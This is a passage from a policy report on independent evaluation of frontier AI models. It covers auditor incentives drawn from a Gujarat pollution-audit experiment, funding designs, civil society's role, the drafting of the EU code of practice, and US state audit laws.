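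The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for the new system and left the rest under the old one. For the selected plants, they made three main changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
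3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same plants soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but checks on those plants showed the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

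Emissions from the plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences among plants. The largest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

The experiment can't show which change had the most effect, because every selected plant got the whole package. Random assignment brings *d* close to zero, since a harsh report no longer affects whether the auditor gets more work. Repeating the readings raises *q*, the chance of discovery. In the $2 million example, either change alone could remove the incentive to soften a report. If harsh reports carry no penalty, the evaluator gains nothing by softening. If the penalty remains but the chance of discovery rises from 2% to 10%, softening costs $1 million and gains only $600,000. To separate the effects, the researchers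 would have needed other groups of plants that each received only one change. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, but that doesn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

The remedy was easier to apply in Gujarat than it would be with AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest teams that test the same AI model may disagree because one put more effort into elicitation, and often there is no agreed limit to compare their results with. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, and a regulator that could punish plants. Without the threat of punishment, more truthful reports might not have reduced pollution.

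AI evaluators probably start from a higher standard, too. Their reputations depend on their public reports, whereas some of Gujarat's auditors worked for fees too low to pay for real measurements. An 80% fall in false reports is therefore a poor prediction for AI. The experiment does support the more general claim that the same people can report differently when the company they examine no longer chooses and pays them.

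### Four ways to take the choice away from developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a central fund, which would need a law requiring companies to pay into it. Several of the group work for evaluation organisations that could receive money from the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits, and finance them through fees from companies that opt in. The federation's separate proposal for federally funded research centres covers the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. Governments can also test models themselves, as CAISI and AISI do.

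| Remedy | Who collects the money | Who assigns the evaluator | Who checks the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central fund | A fund administrator, through mandatory company fees | The administrator, with an independent committee | A separately governed oversight body |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, through opt-in company fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, which also accredits the auditors |
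| Federally funded research centres | The government, through taxes | The Defense Department | The agencies that make the final decision |
| Direct government testing | The government, through taxes | The agency, which uses its own staff | Usually the same agency |

If fees are opt-in rather than mandatory, a company with something to hide could decline to join the clearinghouse, and members could threaten to leave. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million that it can't take back into a trust, which protects the board from punishment over any one decision. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still needs Meta to add money periodically.

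An opt-in system is easier to start because it doesn't have to wait for a law that compels payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have an independent non-profit run its proposed fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns when competitors pool their money.

The research centres rely on the government for money, not on developers. A centre that depends on Defense Department contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the same department, that the agency's benchmark is badly designed.

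### One evaluation under the central fund

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that may help novices grow dangerous viruses, and the law requires an outside evaluation of such models. Under the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the developer would pay the fund a fee based on the expected amount of work before anyone had chosen an evaluator.

The fund administrator would then invite bids, each with a plan for the tests, from organisations that the oversight body had approved for biology. A committee would reject bidders without adequate expertise, security or staff, then compare the prices of the rest. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict, such as one whose lead biologist had just joined a competitor, but it couldn't ask for a different evaluator in the hope of more lenient treatment.

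The winner would receive its fee in stages, after collecting the data, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment. It would earn the same whether the model passed or failed. Paying more for each fault would be a mistake, because it would reward evaluators for exaggerating. The fund administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward a result it liked.

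The findings would go to the developer, the oversight body and, where necessary, a regulator. If the developer had refused to supply a version without safeguards, the dispute would go to a separate arbitrator. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass by withholding information. Later, the oversight body might select the file for a quality check. If the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. A protected reserve would pay for a second team to repeat important tests, and neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto this.

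The plan includes independent assignment, central payment and repeated tests, the three main changes in Gujarat. It would be slow, though. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, and bidding, objections and arbitration could take up much of that time. The administrator could shorten the process by approving a pool of evaluators in advance and assigning them in rotation. But most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet.

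### The case for letting companies pay

Companies throughout the financial system pay for their own audits, and investors generally rely on the results. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept this arrangement but tightened the rules. A committee of the company's board must hire the auditor, auditors can't sell the company certain other services, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their work. The oversight board's mandatory fees are a model for the central fund, but they pay for the inspections, and companies still pay the auditors themselves. The example of finance therefore supports inspecting auditors' work more strongly than it supports paying them centrally.

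In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Companies that issue securities still mostly choose and pay the agencies that rate them. This shows how hard it is to change this kind of market once it has formed, even after an expensive failure.

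AI evaluation lacks some of the safeguards that make company-paid audits tolerable in finance, where accountants have detailed standards and a negligent auditor can face lawsuits and lose its licence. A developer could still copy parts of the arrangement now by having its board appoint the evaluator for a fixed term of several years. This would make it harder for managers to replace the evaluator after one unfavourable report.

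A shortage of qualified people is a more practical objection to strict independence rules. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, relayed warnings that there weren't enough people to evaluate AI systems. It also relayed concerns that auditors become captured by those who hire them. The two problems are connected, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer. If only six teams can run a certain biology test and a strict rule excludes four, random assignment becomes a choice between two. Those two would work with the same few developers repeatedly and would still want to stay on good terms with them. The central fund's grants to new evaluators could gradually reduce the shortage.

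Evaluators who depend on government money can also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and will expose them to more partisan influence. Partly for this reason, it wants private auditors to do the testing, but the clearinghouse it proposes would be a federal body and could face the same influence. An administration that wanted good news about American models could put pressure on the official who assigns the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could sit outside government, which would also free it from government salary caps.

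State funding affects private evaluators as well. AISI is one of METR's donors, so METR would have a conflict of interest if someone asked it to judge AISI's tests.

A company can also pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank by an outside expert, and the bank pays even when the regulator picks the expert. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products, and they can't choose a different reviewer. If the five developers in CAISI's testing programme each paid $20 million a year, the centre would have the $100 million that Jay Obernolte thinks it needs. But it would also have a new reason to keep those companies content, unless Congress set the fees by law and made them mandatory.

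## What do universities and civil society add, and what happens when they are left out?

A tax-funded institute that rarely hears from anyone but developers might start to serve them, just as one that depends on their fees might. Universities and civil society groups are the easiest outsiders to leave out because they don't own the models that an agency needs to test. Officials often mention the two together, but their work differs. Academics mostly check whether a test measures what it should, while civil society groups mostly try to influence what a government tests for and which people it considers.

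### Whether the tests work

A test is valid if its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. In 2025, Kenyan researchers questioned the validity of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical advice. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers objected that HealthBench relied on expert opinion where stronger evidence exists, gave too little attention to tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. A model could therefore score well and still give poor advice in a clinic where malaria is common. The researchers proposed a benchmark based on clinical guidelines instead, but they didn't run any models, so their critique can't show how much the scores would change.

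Translated tests have a validity problem too. AfroBench, from the African language research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks were first written in English. If a model scores lower in Yoruba than in English, the model may be weaker in Yoruba or the translated questions may be flawed.

Academics also repeat developers' tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, replicated the multiple-choice score the following year but found that the percentile seemed to rest on comparisons with February exams, which many people take because they failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. An agency that relied on the original percentile would have overestimated how GPT-4 compared with human candidates,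 even though the score was roughly right.

This kind of checking depends on public methods. Masakhane keeps a public leaderboard for AfroBench and made a smaller version that others can run more cheaply. South African universities released more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages, with a labelling method others can repeat. Openness suits tests of language or medical advice better than tests of weapons knowledge, where secrecy matters more.

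### Legal protection for testers

Academics who test public models without an invitation take a legal risk. Suppose a graduate student wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. The student writes a program that sends the chatbot thousands of questions, some of which break the company's rules. The company could end the project by closing the student's account, or it could threaten to sue.

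A "safe harbour" is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith or close their accounts. Testers of ordinary software already have some protection. Many companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it covers only security research, which leaves out tests for bias. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, raised this gap at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Geiger wanted the law to explicitly cover tests for discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs.

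Geiger also said that real examples of legal fears discouraging research would help the case, which suggests that advocates had few. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers who drop a project rarely publish anything about it.

Someone who wants a bomb recipe could claim to be a researcher, but a safe harbour could exclude most such people by requiring testers to register first, avoid real users' data, and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. Universities could vouch for their own staff and students. Testers would also need to know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that this is often unclear because a flaw in one model can affect every company that builds on it.

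### Which harms, and for whom

Weapons scientists and developers will tend to suggest tests for weapons and hacking. They have less reason to ask whether a model will make sexual images of a real schoolgirl or whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants. Civil society groups bring up these harms because they often work with the people affected.

Who defines the harm matters because an independent test can still be too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Washington advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

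In July 2025, an international network of government institutes tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which is a government body and not a civil society group, brought in the local knowledge that advocates say is missing. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with tools for the agents to use. They also translated test data into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse the hacking tests. Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework.

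### How three joint exercises divided the work

Adan and colleagues examined all three of the network's published exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot on one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The second, in February 2025, covered hacking and ten languages. The researchers made 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise, and coded two main things.

The first was the institute's role in design, meaning whether it led the exercise or one of its parts, added something new such as tasks or metrics, did only language work or analysis, or had no recorded role. The second was whether it ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or had no recorded runs. Three researchers did the coding and settled disagreements by discussion. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot and ran its tests. The table gives the recorded roles in the two later exercises.

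| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Led and ran the main tests | Led and ran the main tests |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran the main tests | Led and ran the main tests |
| Japan | Led and ran its own tests | Language work or analysis, no runs |
| Australia | Added to the design and ran its own tests | Added to the design and ran its own tests |
| France | Added to the design, no runs | Added to the design and ran its own tests |
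| South Korea | Language work or analysis, no runs | Added to the design and ran its own tests |
| EU AI Office | Language work or analysis, no runs | Analysis, and ran its own tests |
| Kenya | Language work or analysis, no runs | Added to the design, no runs |
| Canada | Language work or analysis, no runs | Language work or analysis, no runs |
| United States | Language work or analysis, no runs | Did not take part |

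The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Four others helped design the July 2025 exercise, and of these, only Kenya had no recorded runs. Poverty can't fully explain this, because Canada didn't run any models either.

The pilot's report names only its three leaders, which leaves seven of the 29 records blank, and a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles. The study therefore shows who is recorded as running the tests, but not whether anyone kept Kenya from running them.

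Running the tests matters partly because it gives an institute the chance to notice faulty scoring. In July 2025, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the scoring model. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and a scorer misjudges 30% of all answers, harmful and harmless alike. The scorer would report a harm rate of

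0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 34%.

If the developer then halved the true rate to 5%, the reported rate would fall only to 32%. With a scorer that was wrong 5% of the time, the reported rate would fall from 14% to 9.5%. A Kenyan official who relied on the worse scorer could easily miss a large improvement or deterioration.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. They rated independence as high only for the two teams that controlled both the design of their project and the computing or money behind it. This link between control and independence is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. One of the two teams included researchers from the University of the Witwatersrand, where two of the study's authors work. The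 other, Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, so independent testing of this kind doesn't have to be expensive.

### How developers can capture a consultation

Developers can capture an agency without bribing it. An agency that learns about a model mainly from its developer may adopt the developer's view of which risks matter. It may also soften its criticism to keep its access, because companies can withdraw from the American testing agreements at any time, as The Next Web notes. Officials may also favor developers because they have worked for one or hope to. And if an agency invites only developers, the participants have little reason to challenge their shared assumptions.

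Academics can feel the same pressure. Masakhane's Uhura benchmark tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, where several of its authors worked. None of the access programmes behind the African projects renews automatically, and the companies don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. A team that needs new credits next year has a reason to be careful about what it reports, though this doesn't show that anyone softened a result.

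Each of these routes creates a risk of capture. To show that capture happened, a critic also needs evidence that the agency favoured the developers in a decision it would otherwise have made differently.

By that standard, the White House's plans in the spring of 2026 are suggestive but unproven. The Next Web described a planned working group of technology executives and officials to design a review process for AI models. *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, objected that the group risked "formalizing collaboration with the very companies being evaluated". The institute said the plan left out independent researchers, civil society, labour representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and affected communities. It also wanted AI systems to be monitored after release, which CAISI itself had called "a crucial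 practice".

Executive Order 14409, signed that June, turned the narrow invitation list into policy. It told departments to design the voluntary framework with developers but didn't require them to consult anyone on Data & Society's list. However, the administration already favoured light regulation, so it might have chosen a voluntary system whoever it consulted.

### The EU's code of practice

There is a much fuller record for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act treated developers differently from civil society and academia. According to the text reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the EU's AI Office could invite developers to help draw up the code, while civil society and academia "may support the process".

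Nearly 1,000 participants joined when drafting began in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote successive drafts, and participants could comment at meetings or in writing. The Commission reported that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the Commission promised to share high-level minutes with everyone, without identifying speakers.

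Complaints about this process come mainly from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources were anonymous. Those sources said the promised minutes never reached the other participants. In working-group meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but couldn't post comments, and they could speak only if they had a slot. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

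Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson replied that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the developer workshops. A better defence is that the developers had to carry out the code, so the chairs needed to know what was workable.

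Some critics thought that developers had too small a role. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted that developers made up only about 4% of participants. The European Partnership for Democracy counted 11% from civil society and nearly half from industry. The figures are compatible because most of the companies counted as industry don't develop general-purpose models. But headcounts are a poor measure of influence when one group can talk to the chairs and another depends on its question making the top ten.

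The drafts moved in the companies' direction. Google and Microsoft each argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk, and the third draft took it off the mandatory list. That draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. In a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners objected that risks such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent had also been downgraded. The final code, published in July 2025, did not include discrimination among the four risks that companies must always assess.

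The workshops may not have caused these changes. The companies also lobbied national governments, the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and the Commission had its own plans to cut regulation. Companies could also refuse to sign, which gave the drafters a reason to compromise regardless of how the meetings were run. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Industry groups still called the result too restrictive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, and Meta declined to sign. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless concludes that industry participation shaped the code to a significant extent. Unequal access is well documented and probably affected the text, but the size of the effect is unknown.

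There was also a risk that drafters would get a biased account of participants' comments. The Commission hired three consultancies to support the drafting, and insiders told campaigners that the consultancies' staff reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One, Wavestone, had won a partnership award from Microsoft. Another had become part of Accenture, and the third was a think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. A biased summary would be hard to detect, because few participants would have read all the submissions.

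### The removal of Collin Burns

Officials in Washington acted most forcefully on the movement of staff from AI laboratories into government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. The Next Web reported that Burns had left Anthropic, given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job, and that the White House pushed him out after four days.

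The accounts differ in some details. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

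Concern about Burns's former employer is reasonable, since the director would oversee tests of Anthropic's models. But Burns had given up the stock, and officials could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, though this would have made him less useful. The timing also suggests another motive, because the administration was already in its dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models. If that dispute was the reason, removing Burns did more to show that the institute's leadership depended on the White House's relations with a particular company than to protect the institute from industry. Politicians as well as developers can capture an institute, and its findings may then help or harm companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

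The removal also deprived CAISI of a director who knew from the inside how developers train and test models, and it gave other researchers a reason to hesitate before giving up stock for a government job. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but that doesn't mean Burns would have stayed longer or done better.

### Objections to consulting widely

Wide consultation takes time. The EU's code missed its deadline of May 2, 2025, by more than two months, though it still came out before the rules took effect in August. An agency that has a week to test a model before release couldn't wait that long. But it could ask the public once a year which harms and languages its tests should cover, and then run the tests without further consultation.

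Dividing the work this way also addresses much of the worry about secrecy. A children's charity, for example, can explain how abusers use image generators without seeing classified questions about weapons.

Critics also doubt that advocacy groups represent the people they speak for. Nobody elects these groups, and the ones that take part are often those that can afford to. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that civil society is under-represented on the committees that write technical standards because it lacks money and expertise. During the drafting of the EU's code, some groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Paying participants would help. An agency can also treat a group's submission as evidence about a harm, to be checked like any other evidence, rather than as a vote on behalf of the public.

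Dilution is harder to deal with, because every harm an agency adds to its list takes staff time from the others, and CAISI has little to spare. If a thousand participants each propose a test, officials will have to reject nearly all of them. They may then make much the same choice they would have made anyway and use the consultation to make it look popular. Reporters Without Borders left the EU process, while others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them. One participant who stayed worried that doing so let officials "rubber stamp" the result.

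### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main problem it addresses | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced membership | A narrow invitation list | Officials meet the favoured group separately |
| Disclosed interests | Hidden ties among advisers, staff and contractors | Everyone knows about the tie and nobody acts on it |
| Published reasons | Unexplained decisions in one group's favour | The reasons are vague, or secrecy rules hide them |
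| Separating advice from decision | Advisers who write their own rules | Officials rely on those advisers for the facts |

The EU process already had versions of two of these. Its membership was broad, and its independent expert chairs wrote the drafts for the Commission and member states to approve. Neither feature prevented the dispute, because the developers met separately with the chairs. American law has a similar weakness, since the balance rule for advisory committees doesn't cover separate meetings with individual companies.

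Disclosure would have helped most in the Burns case, if officials did learn of his Anthropic job late. A written rule on former employers, applied before the appointment, could have settled the matter before he gave up his stock. The rule would also have had to treat former employees of every developer alike, making it harder to use against one company.

Publishing reasons would probably have helped most in Europe. If the chairs had listed the submissions for and against each major change, readers could have seen that two competitors had used identical wording about discrimination, and judged the argument's merits. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), on the EU's law for online platforms, passes on an easier recommendation, that officials should say at the start what a consultation is for and how it relates to the final decision. NIST could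 try both with its draft guide to measuring uplift, including by publishing its replies to the main objections once comments close.

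## Where does the law require independent assessment, and what does it demand?

Most of the outside scrutiny that frontier developers accept is voluntary, so they can narrow it or end it. But an Illinois law passed in 2026 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the laws of California and New York contain no such duty. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice accept a similar duty, with exceptions. California and Connecticut have set up schemes to approve evaluators, but no developer has to use one.

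The laws also differ in what the outsider checks. A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with a set of rules, which in Illinois are largely the company's own, while a test of danger measures what the model can do. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises 50 attempts at a biology test before each release. An auditor can confirm from the logs that staff made all 50 attempts and that the model failed every time. But a model with a success rate of almost 6% could still fail all 50, and an auditor who checks only compliance has no reason to test further.

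A rough calculation shows how much a compliance audit can achieve. Suppose 10 of 100 models ready for release are dangerous, and the tests in developers' frameworks catch 60% of the dangerous ones. If every developer runs its tests, six dangerous models are caught and four are released. If a quarter of the developers skip their tests, 5.5 are released on average. Audits that ended the skipping would therefore prevent 1.5 dangerous releases. The other four models would still be released with clean audit reports, because only a better test could catch them.

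### The rules side by side

| | EU code of practice | EU AI Act, Commission's own evaluations | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In use since August 2025 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Enacted September 2026 | Enacted May 2026 |
| Who has duties | Developers that sign and have a model with "systemic risk" | Developers of general-purpose models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Evaluators that want state designation, and AI auditors | No company, since the pilot is voluntary |
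| Subject of the assessment | The model's risks | Compliance with the Act, or the model's risks | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | The evaluator's expertise, independence and methods | AI systems, against the state's risk standards |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The Commission | The developer | Whoever wants an assessment | The state approves up to five organisations |
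| Access | Adequate access, information and time | The model, including its source code | All materials "reasonably necessary" | With the company's consent | With the company's consent |
| Frequency | Each new model, with exceptions | When the Commission sees a need | Yearly | No required assessments | No required assessments |
| Publication | Reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries where necessary | No duty to publish | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | – | – |
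| Consequence of a bad result | The developer must make the risk acceptable by its own criteria | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines for breaches | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for breaches | – | The company may miss out on a benefit in court |

### Europe's code and the Commission's own powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that has "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The Act lets developers do this in-house, but Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter contains a commitment to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model as well. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate security. The developer may not store or analyse their prompts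 and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which helps to keep test questions secret.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, judging by benchmark scores and by whether anything about the design could raise the risk. This is sensible for small updates, though the developer makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

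The second exception lets a developer that would rather not have an evaluator benefit from a shortage of them. The developer could set its security requirements so high that every applicant fails. However, it would have to justify this to the AI Office in its report on the model, and an official who knew the field could spot a pretext.

The code binds only the companies that signed it. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and it could try to do so with internal tests alone.

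The Commission's own powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to determine whether it complies, if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the developer's interfaces or other technical means, including its source code. The developer neither chooses the tester nor sets the scope of this independent testing. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that break the rules or refuse access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

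These powers took effect only on August 2, 2026. They do not require the Commission to test any particular model or to test on a fixed schedule.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each must also retain an independent auditor every year.

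The law calls for these audits to check "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than Kalkar and colleagues' summary of them as audits for catastrophic risk assessments. The main requirement is that the developer follow its own framework. The framework has to address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights, but the law doesn't fix how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back. Another of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer only has to describe its approach to this, and then disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, so it could presumably disclose that none were.

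An auditor may be able to go further, because the same section bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. If the law is read literally, an audit of compliance with the section includes that rule. An auditor who doubted a company's statement that its model can't help build a weapon could then ask for the evidence, and perhaps for a new test. It is unclear whether auditors will read their job so broadly, since the companies will be hiring them.

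The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define financial interest, so it is unclear whether the term covers an auditor that is also a major customer of the developer, as Accenture is of Anthropic. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

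The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. State officials have only slightly better access than the public, because the law entitles them to see the report "with redactions". Another passage exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the Illinois General Assembly expected officials to obtain some, although the audit provisions don't specify how.

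A developer that fails to follow its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises 500 attempts at a test and makes 400 has broken the law, but it would have complied if it had promised only 50. A developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, so critics would at least notice. But SaferAI's researchers found that many existing frameworks are already vague, which makes it hard for an auditor to show that a company has violated them.

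Illinois was following a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus that frontier AI regulation should centre on safety frameworks, which companies write, publish and carry out. Lawmakers can agree on this approach without first agreeing on what counts as too dangerous.

### Licensing evaluators without requiring anyone to use them

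Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors, while California licenses auditors but doesn't require audits. California's SB 813 lets an organisation apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that checks AI systems against set criteria. According to Kalkar and colleagues, applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, and would-be IVOs need the designation by 2028. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (MLex, 2026) reports that the sponsors amended the two bills in June to work together. Both became law in September.

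Neither law requires a developer to hire an evaluator, even for a worrying model. Designation can still help a hospital or an insurer tell a serious evaluator from a bad one, and it lets California set standards before it creates demand for evaluations.

Connecticut's HB 5222 gives companies a legal incentive to have their AI systems independently assessed. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a pilot to assess systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, meaning it can cite the verification in its defence if someone sues over harm from the system. That may attract companies that expect lawsuits. It also makes a careless approval more harmful, because an injured person could then find it harder to win in court.

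Two other states are at earlier stages. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for evaluators, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or let their methods become obsolete.

### One developer in 2028

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has signed the EU code. It is training a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in Chicago and Paris in September 2028.

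Illinois requires the developer's framework to be public and in use by January. Once the developer knows the model will cross the EU threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Its last model was much weaker at biology, so it can't claim that the new one is similarly safe. The developer opens a public call for evaluators and picks a non-profit that specialises in biosecurity. The non-profit tests a version without safeguards and finds that it helps novices plan work on a dangerous virus.

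Under the code, the developer decides whether that risk is acceptable, using criteria it set earlier. The developer adds a filter, the non-profit fails to get past it, and the developer releases the model. The AI Office receives a report on the model that includes the non-profit's findings. To meet Illinois's requirements, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of third parties' role in them.

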